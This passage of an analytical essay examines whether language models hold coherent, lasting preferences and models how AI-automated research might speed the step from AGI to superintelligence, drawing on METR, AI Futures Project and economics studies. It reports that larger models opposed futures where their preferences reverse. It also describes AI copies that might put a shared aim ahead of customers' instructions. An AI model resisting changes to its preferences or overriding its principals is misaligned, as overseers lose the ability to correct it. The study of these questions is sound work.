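Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 76 percent of the time. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more closely those choices resemble those of an agent with a utility function.

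The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, compared with 25 percent for a model that chose by tossing a coin. The largest models also picked their highest-rated option more than 60 percent of the time when they answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

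Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. They consider this worrying, but they do not claim that current models actively resist such changes.

Critics replied that the order of the two options sometimes affected a model's answer more than the outcomes did. Averaging over both orders removes this bias from the ranking, but a preference that changes when the options are swapped may be weak. Critics also objected that the models faced no consequences for their answers, such as having to look after a parrot they said they would like.

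In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) addressed the second objection by making 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between pairs of questions and then answered the one it had picked. More capable models produced fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and cycle frequency was −0.67, or −0.60 without six models that strongly favoured one position on the page. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, such as work in finance or real estate, the correlation without the position-biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

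The models also shared some preferences that no user had given them. They tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Nearly all of them had the strongest preference for questions that led to the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers want AI to do dull work. Because the preferences appear across many separate tasks, they are evidence of some persistence as well as consistency.

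Other tests found less coherence. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to estimate probabilities and make decisions, then inferred the preferences those decisions implied. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as only moderate internal coherence. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' judgements of what a person would pay. If someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, swapping the clock for the lamp should be worth $20 to them. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. This test concerned other people's preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about the models' own.

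### Whether a model works harder for what it prefers

Consistent choices do not prove that a model's preferences control its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first asked each model to choose between outcomes, such as different government policies or rescuing people from different countries. The resulting rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for testing.

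Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, accident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The instructions said that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. A panel of other AI models compared the work without knowing which outcome each piece would fund.

| Comparison | How often the panel preferred the first |
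|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they preferred, since the 51.2 percent result is indistinguishable from chance. They could have done better, because a simple instruction to try hard improved their writing. Their work became worse when the money would go to something harmful, so they did not ignore the sponsor completely. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence that a model will act on it elsewhere.

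The test covered only short writing tasks, and a model might respond more strongly to a real opportunity than to an imaginary sponsor. But it supports distinguishing how consistent a model's preferences are from how much they control its behavior. Consistency has grown with capability, while instructions still seem to control these models much more than their own rankings do.

### What the "hot mess" experiments measured

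Hägele and colleagues approached the question through mistakes. They wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting unpredictably, like a "hot mess". They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

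If the correct answer is 0 and a model always answers 3, its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same total error of 9, but it all comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

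Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Averaging several attempts reduces it, but an AI acting in the world often cannot undo a mistake and try again.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the blogger RobertM, objects to the paper's definition of incoherence. If the correct answer is 0, a model that answers 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half is always close, but its error-incoherence is 1, the highest possible. A superintelligence that made tiny, random errors would therefore count as extremely incoherent even while pursuing its goals very effectively, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. RobertM also argues that most of the paper's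 experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving as models grew.

One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also said that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The researchers had not studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt, which matters more for an agent working on one long project.

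*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about long reasoning. On many questions, a short argument may lead to only one or two of the answers, while longer arguments can lead to any of them. The questions would then make long attempts vary more, whichever model answered them. The experiments are better evidence that current models are unreliable on long tasks than that they lack lasting preferences, since a person with one firm ambition can also give different wrong answers to a hard question.

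### Longer tasks without lasting aims

METR's time horizons indicate more directly what AI can do without lasting aims. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later made a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer time horizons.

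The horizon therefore grew more than 250-fold in about three years, although the models began each task with new instructions and no project of their own. This is good evidence that an AI can do the equivalent of two days' work toward a goal it was given. It is weaker evidence about projects that last for months, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clear goals, while a long project may require an AI to reinterpret its goal or deal with people who want it to fail.

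A simple calculation shows how large that gap could be. If failures occur at a constant rate, a model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours has a 0.5^60 chance of completing a 960-hour project, which is about half a year of full-time work. That is less than one in a billion billion. But if someone divides the project into 60 parts of 16 hours, checks each part reliably and has the model retry the parts it fails, the model needs 120 attempts on average. The plan and the checks then keep the project on course, so the model doesn't need an aim that lasts six months. This works only if someone can divide the project well, recognise failures and undo them.

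Training on longer tasks might still give models lasting aims. Some researchers see little sign of this so far, because models generally do what they are told and stop, whereas a model that liked completing tasks for its own sake might try to get more of them. Others point to tests of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They think the models' behaviour in those tests made sense only if the models also cared about what happened after the task. Caring about what happens later would be more useful to a model trained on projects that last for weeks.

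### A condition of superintelligence or of acting as one agent

Most definitions of superintelligence require only performance. Morris and colleagues, the AI Futures Project, and Genewein and colleagues would all call a system superintelligent if it did the required work for a series of unrelated customers. Under their definitions, a superintelligence would need lasting preferences only if no AI could complete the hardest tasks without them. The evidence supports a more limited requirement, that something must preserve each aim until the task is done. That could be a person, a written plan or a planning service.

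Yudkowsky and Soares's definition comes closest to requiring lasting, integrated preferences, because it describes an AI that no human group could compete with, even in politics or war. Opponents in those contests would try for years to deceive the AI or turn it against its own side. Its aim would have to survive those attacks, since a system that accepted each new instruction would be easy to defeat. But a government could supply that aim and protect it by strictly controlling who may give the AI instructions.

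Integrated preferences are therefore better understood as a condition of acting as a single agent. A hundred thousand copies of an expert AI that serve different customers are a workforce. If they shared a lasting aim and put it ahead of their customers' instructions, they would be one agent working on many projects at once, even though their skill at each task could be the same as before.

Requiring lasting, integrated preferences therefore need not lengthen the interval between AGI and superintelligence. Forecasters who include this requirement in their definition of superintelligence might give a later date, but perhaps not much later, since a very capable AI could help to build a successor with more integrated preferences. The requirement matters more for predicting when AI could pursue its own goals against human wishes. That could happen before superintelligence, if a less capable system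 acquired lasting goals, or long after it, if developers kept to AI services that each do a bounded task.

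## How fast AI research done by AI could lead from AGI to superintelligence

Broader ability, continual learning and more integrated aims could all come from further research, so how soon superintelligence follows AGI depends on how fast that research goes. People still direct the research today. If AI took over the work, and each improvement made it better at finding the next, several years of progress might happen in a few months. But improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and forecasters disagree about which effect is stronger.

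### The loop, step by step

A round of AI research begins with an idea, such as a new way to order the training data. A researcher writes code to test the idea, runs small experiments on the company's computers and decides what the results mean. The ideas that work go into the next model. The next round goes faster if that model does better research than the last one, or if it does the same research with less computing power, which lets the company run more copies.

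AI can speed up one of these steps without making the whole round much faster. If writing code takes half the researchers' time, an AI that wrote code instantly would only double the pace, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. The loop is strongest once AI can do all the steps, but weaker versions can start earlier. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI models already help improve their successors by creating or selecting better training data.

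Exponential growth has a constant rate, like a savings account with fixed interest. With a strong feedback loop, the rate itself would rise, as if the bank paid a higher rate on larger balances. In the equations, this hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a specific date, which mathematicians call a singularity. According to Genewein and colleagues, Ray Solomonoff was the first to discuss this possibility for self-improving AI, in 1985. Real systems meet limits long before growth becomes infinite, so their growth usually follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top. AI has only just begun to automate its own research, so nobody knows where the curve would flatten.

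### A model with one unknown

The simplest model of the loop has two quantities. S is the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given set of computers can do. C is all the research that anyone has done so far. Both start at 1, and the model relates them as follows:

S = C^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research as the number of times S doubles each time C doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total amount of research makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, quadrupling it makes software only twice as efficient.

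Suppose AI now does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers do twice as much research each month, so C grows in proportion to S:

dC/dt = k × S

The constant k sets the initial pace. To double S, C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires C to grow by the same factor from a higher starting point, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research. By then the AI is working twice as fast. The length of each doubling, relative to the one before, is therefore:

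2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r at 0.5, for example, C must rise from 1 to 4 for the first doubling, which takes 3 units of research, and from 4 to 16 for the second, which takes 12. The AI has four times as much research to do but works twice as fast, so the second doubling takes twice as long as the first. When r is 1, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra work, so each doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

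The table shows ten doublings, with four months for the first.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 19 months | 8 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 171 years | 340 years |

When r is near 1, small differences in its value change the forecast a lot. A researcher who puts r at 0.8 expects the ten doublings to take eight years, while one who puts it at 1.2 expects them to take two, even though they disagree only slightly about how fast ideas become harder to find.

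### What the model leaves out

The top and bottom rows of the table are both unrealistic. When r is 2, even an infinite number of doublings would take less than 14 months, and the tenth doubling would take five days. Developers cannot train a large model that quickly, so most of the later improvements would have to wait for the next training run. In practice, r would also probably change over time, since software cannot become more efficient without limit.

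The figure of 340 years in the bottom row applies only if nobody buys more computers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, and that spending on it grows about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would multiply the available computing power by a thousand in a little over five years. So even if r were low, AI could keep improving at roughly its present pace for as long as investors kept paying. In the model, twice as much AI labour also does twice as much research, although research needs computing power for experiments as well as for running the AI.

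The initial doubling time of four months is also an assumption. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three to six each year, so software efficiency now doubles about every five to eight months. A first doubling of four months means that AI researchers start out only somewhat faster than the humans they replace. If the first doubling took two weeks, all ten would take about five months even at an r of 1.

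Ten doublings of software efficiency also need not produce a superintelligence. They make software 1,024 times as efficient, which equals about three years of recent growth in effective compute if that growth is tenfold a year, the conservative rate Genewein and colleagues use. They cite Eth and Davidson (2025), whose work implies a higher rate, at which ten doublings would equal even fewer years of growth. Ten doublings might be enough if superintelligence is three years of ordinary progress beyond AGI, but not if it is fifteen.

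The effect also depends on how gains in efficiency translate into ability. A company that only ran more copies of the same AI would still not meet the definitions of superintelligence that require a lead in quality. If it instead used the thousandfold gain to train a more capable model, the result would depend on how ability grows with effective compute. Genewein and colleagues consider both the possibility that ability grows in proportion to effective compute and the possibility that each equal step in ability needs several times as much effective compute as the last. If each step needed ten times as much, a thousandfold gain would produce only three steps.

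### Estimating the returns to research

If software efficiency doubled three times while total research effort doubled twice, r was 1.5 over that period. Efficiency is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can compare how much computing power old and new methods need to reach the same score. Research effort is harder to define. It may have doubled twice if we count only researchers, but three times if we also count the computers used for experiments, which have grown faster than the staff. In the second case r was only 1, so the same history can support a forecast of either an explosion or steady progress.

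In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used this approach to estimate how far AI could improve itself without more computing power. According to the AI Futures Project, they relied mainly on historical trends in efficiency. They then raised their estimates because better software also produces abilities that the old software would not have gained however efficient it became.

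Davidson and Houlden convert every gain into an equivalent number of additional workers. The AI Futures Project disagrees with this choice of unit because a company with ten times as many researchers may not do as well as one whose researchers choose much better experiments, especially if computers can run only a few experiments at a time. It instead measures the quality of researchers' decisions, which it calls "research taste".

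The group's earlier forecast for *AI 2027* did use r, with values of 1.56 and 2.77 at different points. The group worked backwards to these values from its guess of how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to another, rather than estimating them from historical data on efficiency. At those values, each doubling takes between 64 and 78 percent as long as the previous one, which is close to the top row of the table.

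### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced that forecast with a more detailed model. In it, the company's computing power, its human staff and the work its AI systems can do determine how quickly software improves. Better software and more computing power for training produce a more capable AI, which then does more of the work. The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities and counts how often each result occurs.

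The model follows AI through five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all of an AI company's programmers, using 5 percent of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also replace its researchers, with judgement as good as the best one's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Lead the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median one |
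| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

None of these milestones is AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it. An AI could replace every programmer at a company and still be worse than an ordinary person at many other things. It could also match the median person at most tasks while being a mediocre programmer. The group's forecasts of the time from automated coder to ASI are therefore only a rough guide to how long AGI would take to lead to superintelligence. The group also warns that its translation of research skill into general ability is very rough.

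Research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, matters most after AI has automated coding. By then an AI company has as many programmers as it can use but too few computers to run all the experiments they could write, so choosing better experiments helps more than adding programmers. Lifland estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median one. If AI's research taste improved from the median level to the top level, the same computers would produce about four times as much progress.

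The AI Futures Project asks whether better judgement alone could sustain an explosion. It imagines a company that has fully automated its research, adds no computers and gains nothing more from coding. Faster research improves the AI's judgement, which speeds up research again, but ideas also become harder to find. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last. That corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple model, where ten doublings take eight years. But the doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent they shrink at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* forecast.

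In the full model, growing computing power and better coding also help, so progress is usually faster than this. The results range from ASI arriving a few months after a superhuman AI researcher to an explosion that dies out until the company gets more computers. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance of ASI within a year of an automated coder and a 43 percent chance within three years. He raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes computer chips, and because companies with abundant AI labour may turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

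Whether improvements in judgement sustain themselves depends largely on three estimates: how much better top researchers' choices are than those of median researchers, how quickly AI's judgement improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Most of the difference between the December model and *AI 2027* came from the estimate of how quickly judgement improves. The group based that estimate on how quickly AI has gone from weak to strong human performance on other tasks.

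That evidence is indirect, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on the date of automated coding. He also thinks disagreements about how to build such a model matter more than evidence about its input values. The group's own experience supports this. *AI 2027* had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the rate of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. This was wrong because the remaining ideas get harder to find. After the group corrected this and made other changes, its median date for a superhuman coder moved three to five years later, a larger shift than any new evidence had caused.

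### How the model changed in 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced a new way to estimate when coding will become fully automatic, by extrapolating from how much AI speeds up programmers today. They extrapolate the gain, which is the speed-up minus one. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

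The August update also made two changes to the forecast speed of takeoff, one slowing it and the other speeding it up. In the earlier forecasting model, a company benefited from better algorithms immediately. The new one includes the time needed to train an AI with them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's judgement improves after seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation. Its preliminary tests suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already chose as well as human experts on research tasks with answers that a computer could check. Many important research decisions have no such answers, and outsiders cannot yet examine the tests.

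Some of the adjustments are openly based on judgement. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead suspected that real research involves delays that simple models leave out, so in a quarter of his simulations he made AI take at least six months to get from automated coding to top-expert level. To allow for automated chip production, he also gave each simulation a maximum length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

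If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast in November, the takeoff that follows may be faster than if it arrives later. In the December model, when a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, doubling times shrank faster than in *AI 2027* in 35 percent of simulations, about twice the overall share. Kokotajlo was not sure that this connection was real, because a later start would give companies more time to accumulate computers, which might make a late takeoff extremely fast.

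### Automated researchers without superintelligence

Kokotajlo discussed the same interval with someone who wrote another detailed scenario, which runs to 2040. In that scenario, Anthropic has AI in 2028 that is superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research. Superintelligence does not follow quickly, because progress depends on experiments that need a lot of computing power. The automated researchers are also vastly better than people at short tasks but not at choosing what to investigate. The writer expects their judgement to improve as they train on longer projects and build up shared knowledge of which methods work.

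Kokotajlo agreed that experiments would slow down the AIs doing the research. But he calculated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the point the scenario reaches in 2027 or 2028. The two therefore expect similar AI at about the same time but disagree about what happens next.

Part of the difference may be in what they mean by an automated researcher. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a superhuman AI researcher must have judgement as good as the best human researcher's. The AI in the other scenario lacks that judgement and is closer to an automated coder with some research skills. If AI took another two years to acquire it, superintelligence could still arrive within a year of Kokotajlo's milestone, three years after AI became superhuman at research in the other scenario's sense.

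The rest of the disagreement is about how AI acquires judgement. AI can practise millions of short coding tasks, but it may take a year to find out whether a decision about the direction of a research programme was right. If AI must learn from many such decisions, its judgement will improve slowly however fast it writes code. If judgement comes from general ability, as the P-Zero results tentatively suggest, the delay could be short or already over.

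### What METR found at Anthropic

The most important new evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which it published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. They compared progress in October 2026 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

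METR estimated that the pace of AI progress had doubled overall, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the change to AI but called that figure very uncertain. This implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

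Few forecasters had expected this. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a survey in which the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave it 8 percent. The 2026 estimate uses a different measure and a smaller speed-up, so it does not settle the question, but it makes 8 percent look low. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.

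The estimate depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. In its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, the company had calculated a speed-up of 1.7 times without the newest ones. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. A single jump would be weak evidence for a feedback loop, which should produce continuing acceleration.

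METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate how much AI has improved at ordinary work, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

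Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions, saying that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

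### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's output is different from a company's progress. An earlier METR study of programmers found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought that figure was too low because the programmers who expected the most from AI were less willing to take part.

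A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with much slower progress for the company. If AI made 45 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research would go only 1.7 times as fast overall:

1 / (0.55 + 0.45/12) ≈ 1.7

On these figures, making the automated part faster would help very little, because even if it took no time, the overall speed-up would only reach a factor of 1.8. Further acceleration would require automating more of the remaining 55 percent. METR's interviews suggest that this part is still large, because people at Anthropic use AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw signs that AI would soon make more contributions entirely on its own, but McCandlish interprets METR's findings to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

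Other companies have mostly described their progress without publishing comparable figures. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", according to *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist. Two weeks later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. Both men have an interest in telling investors that Google is keeping up.

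### Evidence from everyday work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He prefers data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI at work, which is messier than tests a computer can mark. One of his measures is the length of research task that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results implied, widening the gap between the forecasts and everyday work.

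Naam's data also come from the companies, and four months is a short time to judge a trend. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. So his evidence and METR's mostly cover different companies as well as different kinds of task.

Both sets of findings could be correct if AI is improving twice as fast at well-defined tasks but slowly at long, untidy ones. The speed of the feedback loop would then depend on which kind of task makes up the rest of AI research. Writing and testing code is mostly well defined, but choosing a research direction is not. If AI's weakness at untidy work extends to research judgement, Naam's data support the scenario in which superhuman programmers arrive years before superintelligence.

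Some METR staff draw a more alarming conclusion from the evidence at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra wrote that some of it "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she also called for far more and better evidence. Based on METR's study, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

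A short calculation shows how uncertain such an extrapolation is. METR's range and its 80 percent figure imply that AI now makes Anthropic's research about 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast, with 1.7 as the central value. If the gain over research without AI doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo guessed for coding, then a year later research would be about twice as fast as without AI at the low end, almost five times as fast in the central case and more than eight times as fast at the high end. Other parts of research may improve more slowly than coding.

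Researchers cannot infer r from these measurements either. Even if r is well below 1, AI can speed up research for several years by taking over more of the work, because each newly automated task removes a delay. Once no tasks are left to automate, progress on a fixed stock of computers speeds up only if r is above 1. The doubling at Anthropic is good evidence that the loop has started, but people still direct the research there, so it is much weaker evidence of how fast the loop would run without them.

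## What could slow the step from AGI to superintelligence

An AI that could do all the thinking in AI research would still need chips for experiments, data to learn from and, for some questions, results from the physical world. A shortage of any of these could hold back progress after AGI, and people could also decide to slow it down. How much each factor matters depends on how AI develops.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more compute. New methods would replace or greatly change the way developers now train neural networks. Collectives of AGIs could outperform any human organisation even if no single member was a genius. Self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Developers can follow all four routes at once, so an obstacle that slows one may not slow the others.

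| Brake | Routes it mainly affects | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good data | Scaling; self-improvement, if AI trains on its own output | Simulations, practice, better use of data |
| Money, chips and energy | Scaling, collectives, self-improvement | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency |
| Limits of today's neural networks | Scaling | New methods |
| Ideas become harder to find | New methods | Artificial researchers |
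| Abstraction barrier | Scaling, self-improvement | Learning from the physical world; collectives |
| No good test of superhuman ability | Scaling, self-improvement | Tests that AI helps to build |
| Waiting for experiments and new chips | Self-improvement | Fewer or better-chosen experiments |
| Cost of coordinating agents | Collectives | Faster communication between AIs |
| Deliberate slowing | All four | Economic and military competition |

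Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each factor would slow progress, though they suspect that the growing difficulty of finding ideas is a minor one. They cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more human researchers takes years, but if effective compute keeps growing at recent rates, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year.

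### Compute for experiments

To test a new training method, researchers have to train models with it, which can occupy many chips for weeks. Suppose this waiting takes up a fifth of research time and AI does everything else a hundred times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of only 4.8:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8

Infinitely fast researchers would raise that to 5. But the example assumes nobody can reduce the waiting. Better researchers might need less compute because they choose more promising experiments, run smaller ones or stop failing ones early.

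Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research effort, F, combines compute for research, K, with labour, L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how much compute matters. The table shows what happens when labour grows a hundredfold while the stock of chips stays fixed, with γ at 0.2.

| σ | Meaning | Growth in research effort |
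|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute | None |
| 0.5 | Equivalent to the example above | 4.8 times |
| 1 | The borderline case, where F = K^0.2 × L^0.8 | 40 times |
| 2.58 | Labour easily replaces compute | 71 times |

Extra labour can increase research effort without limit if σ is 1 or above, but only up to a limit if σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes a software-only explosion possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. Their second was −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

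The two estimates differ because the first measures compute as raw computing power, while the second measures it as the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its newest models. If a company's compute for research and the compute used to train its newest model both grow a hundredfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before.

Over the decade, raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the scale of the newest models became more expensive. The companies also spent a shrinking share of their money on wages. If the price of raw compute is the right measure, they shifted their spending toward the input that was getting cheaper, as firms do when one input can replace another. If the price of an experiment is the right measure, they spent a larger share on compute even as it became more expensive, which suggests they could not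 do without it.

Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which seriously weakens the second estimate.

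In September 2026 both of them co-wrote a broader review with economists and AI researchers, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They call the earlier findings inconclusive and offer no new estimate of σ. They propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

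Even good historical data might not settle the matter, because automation would change the balance between labour and compute so much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate divides the ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) the chips could produce each day by the 500,000 tokens a model produces on a day's research task. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

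Newer experiments test directly whether thought can replace compute. *TasteVal* (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at three effort settings. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The more the model thought, the higher its "compute multiplier", a measure of how much its choices get out of the available compute. This gives some support to those who expect a software-only jump, but four settings cannot show whether the gains would continue if AI thought a thousand times longer.

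Less capable agents may not be limited by compute. When *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent faster chips for eight research projects, the agent's average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. Poor experimental design limited the agent's work instead. Compute could become the limit once agents design experiments well.

### Research tasks that still need people

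Human labor could run short as well as compute. While AI can do only part of AI research, the rest has to wait for people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this delay but leaves out compute for experiments.

In his model, researchers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the tasks that remain, which softens the limit. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, research effort can grow by at most:

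(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a figure he takes from an existing model of AI automation. If people still do a fifth of the tasks, the ceiling is about 62 times the original effort. It would be only five times the original effort if no task could replace another.

The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks, but that alone does not sustain an explosion. On a fixed stock of chips, AI that takes on more tasks has less computing power for each, so it must also become more efficient. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In 49 percent of them, AI took over tasks and gained efficiency fast enough. In 37 percent, it took over tasks fast enough but its efficiency grew too slowly, and in 7 percent the reverse happened.

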